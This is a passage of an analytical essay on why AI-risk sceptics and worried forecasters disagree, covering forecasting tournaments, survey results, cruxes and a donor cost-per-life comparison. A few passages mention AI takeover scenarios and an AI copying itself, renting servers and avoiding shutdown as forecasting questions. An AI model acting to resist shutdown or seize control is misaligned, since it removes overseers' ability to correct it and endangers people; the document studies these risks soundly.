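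The groups' forecasts of economic growth didn't overlap. The worried participants gave chances from 15% to 75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics gave chances from 0.1% to 11.2%. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the danger. Across both groups, ten people thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four thought it would make no difference.

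Part of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous, and that part depends on empirical beliefs about robots, regulation and how quickly businesses change. But the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly probably influenced all of their beliefs on these questions.

### Whose change of mind would count

The last explanation was that the groups differed in ways that went beyond AI, including in epistemic temperament. They started from opposite assumptions about which claim was extraordinary and which past cases to compare AI with. The researchers also saw that the two sides counted different things as evidence. A sceptic told an opponent on a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory" when the two meet. Another sceptic said that college discussions of thought experiments had taught them to distrust such arguments.

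The forecasts show the same difference. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If a theoretical solution appeared by 2030, and most people who had thought carefully about it agreed that it should work, the median worried participant's estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. A demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold and leave the median worried participant's unchanged.

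Rosenberg and colleagues also asked whether the experts each group trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. If that happened, the median sceptic's own estimate would move to 1%. For the worried group, the most informative question that could be answered by 2030 was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. If they did, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%.

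| Question | Share of the maximum value for sceptics | Share for the worried |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become much less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

The median sceptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers changing their minds. Whether the researchers would do so was also the question most likely to drive the groups apart, and it would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. One sceptic explained that if these researchers couldn't convince them now, there was little reason to follow when the researchers changed their minds.

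The researchers doubt that participants meant to copy their peers. They think it more likely that people took a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared. That is rational, but it makes a dispute very hard to settle, because each side will discount evidence that comes through the other side's experts.

However, the two questions aren't directly comparable, because the first is about people becoming more worried and the second is about people becoming less worried, and good news can't lower an estimate of 0.1% by much. To test trust fairly, the researchers would have had to ask the sceptics how they would respond if alignment researchers doubled their estimates. Even so, seven of the nine sceptics who answered the second question said the scenario wouldn't change their estimate at all, whereas a collapse in AI investment would have halved the median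 sceptic's estimate. Distrust is therefore probably part of the explanation.

The study covered only AI, so it can't show that people have any of these habits when they reason about other topics. The researchers would like to test that on other debates, and to find out whether people who trust theoretical arguments more are also more accurate. They say they don't know why the groups differ, but suggest some mixture of knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives.

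### Weaknesses in the evidence

The study closely examined two small groups, with 22 participants in total. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that, after accounting for chance, many of their cruxes don't reliably rank above others. The 121 pairs reuse the same 22 people, so they don't make the sample larger.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about what to conclude from how little the participants changed their minds. A superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament, but not in the second study, said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one probably is too if careful people remain unconvinced after many hours. Another reader replied that the researchers had chosen the participants because they disagreed. The superforecaster agreed but pointed out that the 2022 superforecasters hadn't been chosen that way and hadn't changed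 their minds much either. A third reader objected that superforecasters earn their title on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several participants who were worried about AI had forecasting records at least as good.

Selecting people for their disagreement weakens the evidence considerably. They would probably have kept their views whether the arguments were good or bad, so their persistence has a likelihood ratio not far from 1. The same reasoning applies to the worried group, whom the sceptics' arguments had failed to persuade.

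Open Philanthropy paid for the second study. Its staff also recommended members of the worried group and some of the sceptics' reading, and a panel of its researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The worried participants may therefore have shared more assumptions than worried people in general do, so the 20% may not represent that wider group. The staff's recommendations are less likely to explain why the sceptics were not persuaded, since the funder had good reason to recommend the people who could argue the case best.

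The conditional forecasts are even less reliable. In a ten-minute exercise, the worried group was asked to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and their median estimate of an eventual catastrophe was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, which is below where they had started. Individual answers to the second version ranged from 6% to 90%. The researchers also discarded thirteen forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. The worried participants often expected particular AI policies to barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. The 5.35% figure for the best crux was calculated from forecasts like these, so it is less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

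Some of the wording was also ambiguous, and people who read it differently would give different probabilities. On another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked what an AI would have to do to avoid shutdown. It might only need to rent servers from several companies so that its copies could restart one another, or it might have to break into secure private computing centres, which would take a team of human engineers.

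The definition of an existential catastrophe drew a similar complaint. One commenter thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they would call existential catastrophes. For example, AI systems might seize control, kill hundreds of millions of people and then run a booming economy in which the survivors had a tiny share of the wealth. The definition would exclude this because the population would stay above a million and output above $1 trillion. The institute answered that its worried advisers had thought the definition covered enough, and that it hoped to find a better one. A looser test narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the median worried participant still gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

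Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or given, could also have limited how much people changed their forecasts. Participants in the tournament gave their first forecasts before they heard the other side, and the sceptics had already recorded a figure below 1% before the second study. Neither study compared these participants with people who read both cases before giving a number, so the size of the effect is unknown.

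The sceptics' numbers are not a reason for complacency, since many of the sceptics themselves considered them worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That sceptic could put the risk 25 times lower than a worried participant did and still want the same government policy.

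## How each habit of reasoning has fared as AI forecasts came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions (counting each part of a question separately) had an answer. The organisers published the scores in September 2025 and summarise them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of four measures of AI progress.

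| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

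Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four measures. The experts gave the actual outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. These outcomes weren't independent, because general improvement in language models raised all the scores together. If they count as one surprise, they were about 2 to 4 times as probable on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters', rather than the roughly 65 times that multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent.

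AI experts haven't always judged the speed of AI progress better than other forecasters. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on two difficult benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, their forecasts were too low, as were those in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress even more.

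By contrast, the tournament's forecasters expected too much progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

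Someone who doubted all forecasts of rapid change would have done well on green technology and badly on AI. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. This may not reflect a single habit, since the people who know most about carbon capture are rarely those who know most about language models, and each group may just expect a lot from its own field.

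Across all 38 questions, neither side did clearly better. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored much lower, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### "No change" and "extend the trend"

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One predicts that a quantity will stay at its present value, and the other that it will keep changing at its recent rate. Both are outside views in the loose sense that Kokotajlo complained about, since neither requires any idea of why the quantity changes. But they can give very different forecasts. If the best score on a test rose from 10% to 20% over the past year, the "no change" rule predicts 20% next year. The trend rule might predict 30%, by adding another ten points, or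 40%, by doubling the score again.

Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either the "no change" rule or the trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, and none that it beat the trend.

The outside view did well here, partly because of the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The "no change" rule will always give forecasts that are too low on an AI benchmark whose scores rise every year. A sceptic who relies on that rule and a worried person who extends the trend can both claim that the tournament supports their method, and they will still disagree about AI.

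Extrapolating from trends can mislead too. On a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, a new OpenAI model scored more than 75%.

Deciding which past years to treat as the trend is also hard. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explains why his forecasts from early 2025 were too slow. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. The faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The choice of years mattered for Laplace's rule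 as well, but in Todd's case events showed within eighteen months which choice was better.

### Accurate forecasters and their fears

The institute split the participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. If good short-range forecasters had been consistently more or less worried about 2100 than bad ones, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. But the correlations between accuracy and belief in the various dangers were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy is so far little help in deciding whose long-range estimates to trust.

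With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the result makes a strong link between skill and worry unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. Luck in the scores also makes any link look weaker than it is. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so someone could have scored well by forecasting other subjects, such as hydrogen, accurately.

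Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found something similar with questions that were all about AI. Even in a year of rapid progress, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as everyone else at predicting what would happen in 2025. People can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reflect progress towards human-level AI.

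Neither the worried nor the sceptics can therefore use this record to settle the argument about extinction. It undermines both the claim that superforecasters' low estimates deserve special trust because of their track record and the claim that people who were less wrong about AI's progress must be right about its danger.

### What the forecasters thought by 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Some of its forecasts went out of date almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters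 Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the new model's lead was less dramatic than it looked.

The eighth survey ran in April and May 2026 and repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Panel members predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

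| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected importance by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Same question, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' estimates moved by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, which halved the gap between the two groups. Most individuals changed their estimates little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did on the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median year for it was also slightly earlier, 2047 against the experts' 2050.

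Even these forecasts soon looked slow. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

So the superforecasters were no longer unusually sceptical about the speed of AI, but it is less clear whether they were still unusually sceptical about its danger. The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Each forecaster answered once assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming that it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives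 the experts' median answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. The institute's summary of the 2026 survey has no superforecaster median to compare with the experts' 2% and 10%, so it doesn't show whether the gap persists. The expert panels also differ, since the newer one includes many economists and others who don't specialise in AI risk.

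Superforecasters now think smaller AI disasters are more likely than experts do, a reversal of the earlier order. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters were still more hopeful about AI as a whole, since someone can expect serious accidents and also think that people will cope with them. In the eighth survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

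Critics had found a fault in how the institute described one of the panel's earlier results. The institute had reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. Someone who was 51% sure that a third of the panel would choose it and someone who was 99% sure of this would give the same answer, so the answer isn't a probability. The institute corrected its wording. The catastrophe figures don't have this problem, because forecasters had to assume a scenario instead of estimating its chance. But the 23% can't be used as a weight to combine the slow and rapid columns into a single estimate of the risk. The AGI dates likewise refer to when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

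In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary of an earlier survey misrepresented superforecasters' views on when AI would overtake them at forecasting. That dispute doesn't involve any of the figures above.

### Almost everyone was too slow

In his October 2026 review, Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected those leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

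Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

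The biggest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

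Todd took a side in the debate he is reviewing, arguing in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he lists his own errors, and some of his findings favour the sceptics. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new abilities can arrive quickly but affect the economy slowly.

Long explicit arguments, which sceptics distrust, have a mixed record on the pace of AI. Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, partly by comparison with the brain, and then when someone could afford it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits the report with foreseeing the current boom and says most of its challengers at the time were wrong. The report's reasoning held up better than its central forecast of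 AGI in the 2050s, which he now considers implausibly late.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has come closer than most forecasts. The project estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. That is a good result for a story with so many specific steps, but it is a famous forecast and may not be typical. Nobody has scored all the detailed models of AI progress from that time, so we can't tell whether such models usually do better than simple trends.

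According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which tracked a set of well-known forecasters, all of those who changed their dates for AGI during 2025 pushed them later, except Todd. Between January and April 2026, everyone who made a change moved to an earlier date.

In November 2026, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Forecasters then revised their dates again. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, a change covered in articles such as Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

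The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting, and says many of the revisions look like people correcting an earlier failure to update. If he is right, that failure was a fault in their reasoning, whichever side they are on, because a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to shorten their estimate should shorten it now.

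In their 2023 study, Hadshar and colleagues identified the best crux as whether evaluators will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. That question stays open until the end of 2030, and METR's November report addressed a different one, the speed of AI research.

### From pace to danger

A person who underestimated how fast AI would advance has a reason to raise their estimate of the danger, since faster progress leaves less time to find ways of controlling AI. Both optimistic and pessimistic panel members gave this reason in the ninth survey. The experts' median estimate for 2100 rises from 2% in the slow scenario to 10% in the rapid one, which multiplies the odds by about 5.4.

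Suppose the median sceptic of 2023, who put the risk at 0.12%, went from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress. Multiplying the odds by 5.4 would raise the estimate to about 0.65%, and the odds would have to rise by another factor of about 38 to reach the worried group's 20%. This is only a rough guide, because the panel's question was about the death of a tenth of humanity and the 2023 study's was about an existential catastrophe. The real change should be smaller, because the sceptics already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100.

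But the speed of AI progress matters more if the sceptics' forecasts beyond 2100 are also counted. For the broad set of bad outcomes in the 2023 study, their median was 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the following century. If everything they expected happened a century sooner, both periods would fall before 2100 and the total would be about 20%, compared with the worried group's 35%. Adding separate medians isn't strictly valid, and nothing so far implies a shift of a hundred years. Even so, a sceptic whose low estimate depends mainly on having plenty of time has more to reconsider than one who thinks people will keep control however fast AI improves.

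Surveys of AI researchers also suggest a loose connection between how soon they expect advanced AI and how dangerous they think it will be. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports the latest results of a series that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Between the 2023 survey and the one from December 2024, the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, the date had moved from 2059 to 2047 while the median risk stayed at 5%. Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. The question about risk also set no deadline, so expecting AI sooner need not have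 changed a researcher's answer.

Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. When the tenth panel survey, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits, forecasters expected rapid progress to bring more than a million fewer deaths from diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A high score in mathematics shows that a system is capable, but not what it will try to do or whether people could stop it. The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on those steps in his argument, and the forecasts that have come due have hardly tested them.

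The absence of an AI catastrophe so far does not vindicate the sceptics either. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, someone who estimated 1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99%, and someone who estimated 0.08% will have given it 99.92%. The likelihood ratio is 0.991, so the outcome would barely favour the lower estimate, even though that estimate is about a twelfth of the higher one.

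AI systems now make forecasts too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers now need to learn how far this skill extends to less ordinary ones. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which such systems estimate the risks from AI. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The systems earned their good record on the same sort of question as the superforecasters, so it gives no more assurance about extinction than theirs does.

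Harford sees an advantage in the project's questions about smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, because people can observe those and may learn something about larger risks from them. That would help most if the worried and the sceptical expected different numbers of small disasters, but on the institute's panel, at least, they may not. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the chance of it happening by 2031 is one in four. Combined with their estimates for 2050, this puts the chance of such an event by 2031 at about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Whether one happens by then will therefore hardly show which group judges AI better.

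## How much of the divergence these habits explain

A donor has to decide how to spend this year's money without waiting until 2100 to find out which group of forecasters was right. The disagreement matters in practice when accepting a lower probability would lead the donor to fund something other than work on AI risk.

### From a probability to a budget

As an illustration, suppose $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a thousandth of its size, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If the risk is 20%, the money saves on average:

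0.2 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 1.6 million lives

That works out at $625 a life. If the risk is 0.12%, the same money saves 9,600 lives on average, at about $104,000 each.

For comparison, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the largest grant GiveWell has made, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects it to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* gives a range of about $3,000 to $8,000 across all the places where GiveWell supports such campaigns. The AI work costs less than a sixth as much per life as the nets if the AI risk is 20%, but 25 times as much if the risk is 0.12%. The costs are about equal at 3%, the probability of extinction that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament.

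| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Cost per life, counting people now alive | Cost per life, also counting ten quadrillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $625 | 0.05 cents |
| 3% | $4,200 | 0.3 cents |
| 0.12% | $104,000 | 8 cents |

Nobody knows how much safety $1 billion would buy. If it removed a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point with the nets would fall from 3% to 0.3%, which is still above the sceptics' median. If it removed only a ten-thousandth, the break-even point would rise to 30%, and the worried group should prefer nets too. Disagreement about how easily people can reduce the risk could therefore reorder the list as much as disagreement about the size of the risk. The example also assumes that the catastrophe comes soon. If it came in the 2090s, most of the 8 billion would already have died of other causes.

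The estimates for nets and for AI also rest on very different evidence. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell staff compared nearby households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found fewer malaria infections and fewer child deaths on the side with nets, and paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. Half of GiveWell's range of estimates for the grant's value lies within a factor of about four, whereas the two figures for AI differ by a factor of 167. Someone wary of acting on speculation might buy the nets even if their best guess for AI were 20%.

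If the ten quadrillion future people in the third column are included, the AI work costs about eight cents a life even at the sceptics' 0.12%, far less than nets. Nets would be the better buy only for someone who put the risk below about 1 in 41 million, and the most sceptical participant at the end of the 2023 study put it at one in a million. For a person who accepts the third column, the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't affect the choice between AI and malaria, though it could still affect the choice between AI and another threat to the whole future, such as engineered diseases.

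But accepting the third column takes a good deal of tolerance for speculation. Giving three of the claims Thorstad doubts a 1% chance each would discount future lives to a millionth of their value. At a probability of 0.12%, the cost would then rise to about $46,000 a life, and nets would again be cheaper. At 20% it would be about $280, and AI would be cheaper. So the habits of reasoning that set the probability matter most to people who count only the living or who doubt the long future. People who are confident about the long future can disagree a lot about the probability and still agree on what to fund.

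### Opposed arguments from a podcast

Knowing where the two sides' arguments conflict helps in working out how much the habits contribute. The 2023 study took weeks of its participants' time, but *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) did without participants by using language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It covered almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours and have included many prominent people on both sides.

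The models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model settled the differences. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. The interviews contained 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones, which makes 9,222 possible pairs. Koçak and colleagues dropped 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, and asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each remaining pair. The conclusions were incompatible in 7,526 pairs, and the models found at least one specific point of conflict in 7,477 of those.

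Some disagreements are only consequences of others. If two people disagree about how fast AI will improve, they will probably also disagree about whether safety work can keep up, and settling the first question might settle the second. The researchers therefore counted "root" disagreements separately from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. They then compared each type of premise's share of the roots with its share of all premises. The two shares should be about equal if people were equally likely to disagree about everything they mentioned.

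| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 6% |

Guests on the two sides talked a lot about facts but disagreed about them only half as often as that would suggest. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about predictions or causes. Value judgements played a small part, although the models could detect them. In a smaller debate about AI companions, value judgements made up a third of the points of conflict, because some guests doubted that a relationship with a machine was worth having even if it made people less lonely. Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration also found that the dispute over AI risk was not mainly moral.

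These categories record what people disagree about, and people can disagree about the same forecast for many reasons. The researchers say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. None of the five types covers standards of evidence, so if a guest claims that thought experiments are poor evidence, or that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists, the researchers have to classify that claim under a type meant for something else.

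In one pair, Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks people can manage the risks, said that people have always developed countermeasures when a new technology brought new dangers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, said that extinction allows no second chance. The models recorded a factual disagreement about whether the history of countermeasures applies to mistakes that nobody can undo, which is a dispute over a reference class. In the debate about jobs, the researchers treat a similar question, whether earlier waves of automation are a good guide to this one, as a forecast. Disagreements that come from the choice of comparison cases are therefore scattered among the categories, and no row of the table, or sum of rows, measures temperament.

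Two other results are more relevant to habits of reasoning. Across all the topics the guests discussed, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. This fits the idea that worried people trust longer arguments, but the difference is small, and the researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt they needed to argue harder. The researchers also found that, after controlling for topic, the two sides used much the same mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. This counts against the idea that one side argues from theory and the other from the record, because the mixes ought to differ if that were so. The two sides might still give the same kinds of premise very different weights.

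The percentages also reflect only the number of disagreements, not how much each one affects anyone's probability. One disagreement about whether AI systems will have their own goals could matter more than ten smaller ones, so 11.1% doesn't mean that values account for 11.1% of the gap between 20% and 0.12%. The guests weren't matched for knowledge or values, and most never debated each other. The models also had to fill in unstated premises for about three-quarters of all conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with AI-written summaries and didn't check how the disagreements were sorted into types.

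Temperament may also be hard to detect in a transcript. If James was right that people rarely admit to it when they argue, podcast guests are unlikely to admit to it either.

### Do sceptics know less?

Perhaps many sceptics haven't come across the arguments. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, went to about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, of whom 111 answered. Of these, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.

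Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for around 5% of the variation in the answers. The effect of familiarity looks larger when the results are given as percentages: 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always switch off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of everyone else.

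Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. However, about a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are also worried, and they may account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Field tested the idea more directly by giving each person one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None of the texts changed people's views much. But they took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that stage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

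In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found bigger changes after a longer session. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised common objections, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after the hour-long event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

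The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The others fell in between, and the more they already knew, the less likely they were to raise their estimates. This is what one would expect if an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it.

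The event can't show that ignorance explains scepticism. Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave similar estimates to people who knew a lot, unlike in Field's survey. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting average was far above the 5% that the median AI researcher gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they ought to move towards the speaker's view. Newcomers also heard a two-sided discussion with the guest on one side, so a rise in their estimates is weak evidence of what they would think after hearing an equally able sceptic.

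Even if the arguments caused the whole rise, it was small compared with the disagreement. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same factor would take someone from 0.12% to 0.16%, while reaching 20% from 0.12% takes a factor of 208.

### Who enters the field and whom they listen to

Self-selection into AI safety research could also explain part of the gap. In Field's survey, respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Studying the problem may have made the safety researchers worried, or worry may have led them to study it, and a survey taken only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

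In 2023 the organisers added a second kind of selection by recruiting people because they disagreed. The AI experts' odds of extinction in the 2022 tournament were about eight times the superforecasters', or three doublings. In the later study, the worried group's odds of catastrophe were 208 times the sceptics', or 7.7 doublings. Measured in doublings, more than half of the 2023 gap may therefore reflect whom the organisers invited. The comparison is loose because the later study counted permanent collapse as well as extinction, and it doesn't explain why one person is at 0.12% and another at 20%. The general difference between experts and superforecasters that remains to be explained is about three doublings.

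Professional training may also explain some of the divergence. Field borrows a distinction from Steinhardt between two ways of thinking about AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People who take the philosophical approach start from the limiting case of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. The safety researchers in the survey knew the theory of AI safety well but were less familiar than academics with some of the harder ideas in machine learning, which would fit their having come to the subject by a different route.

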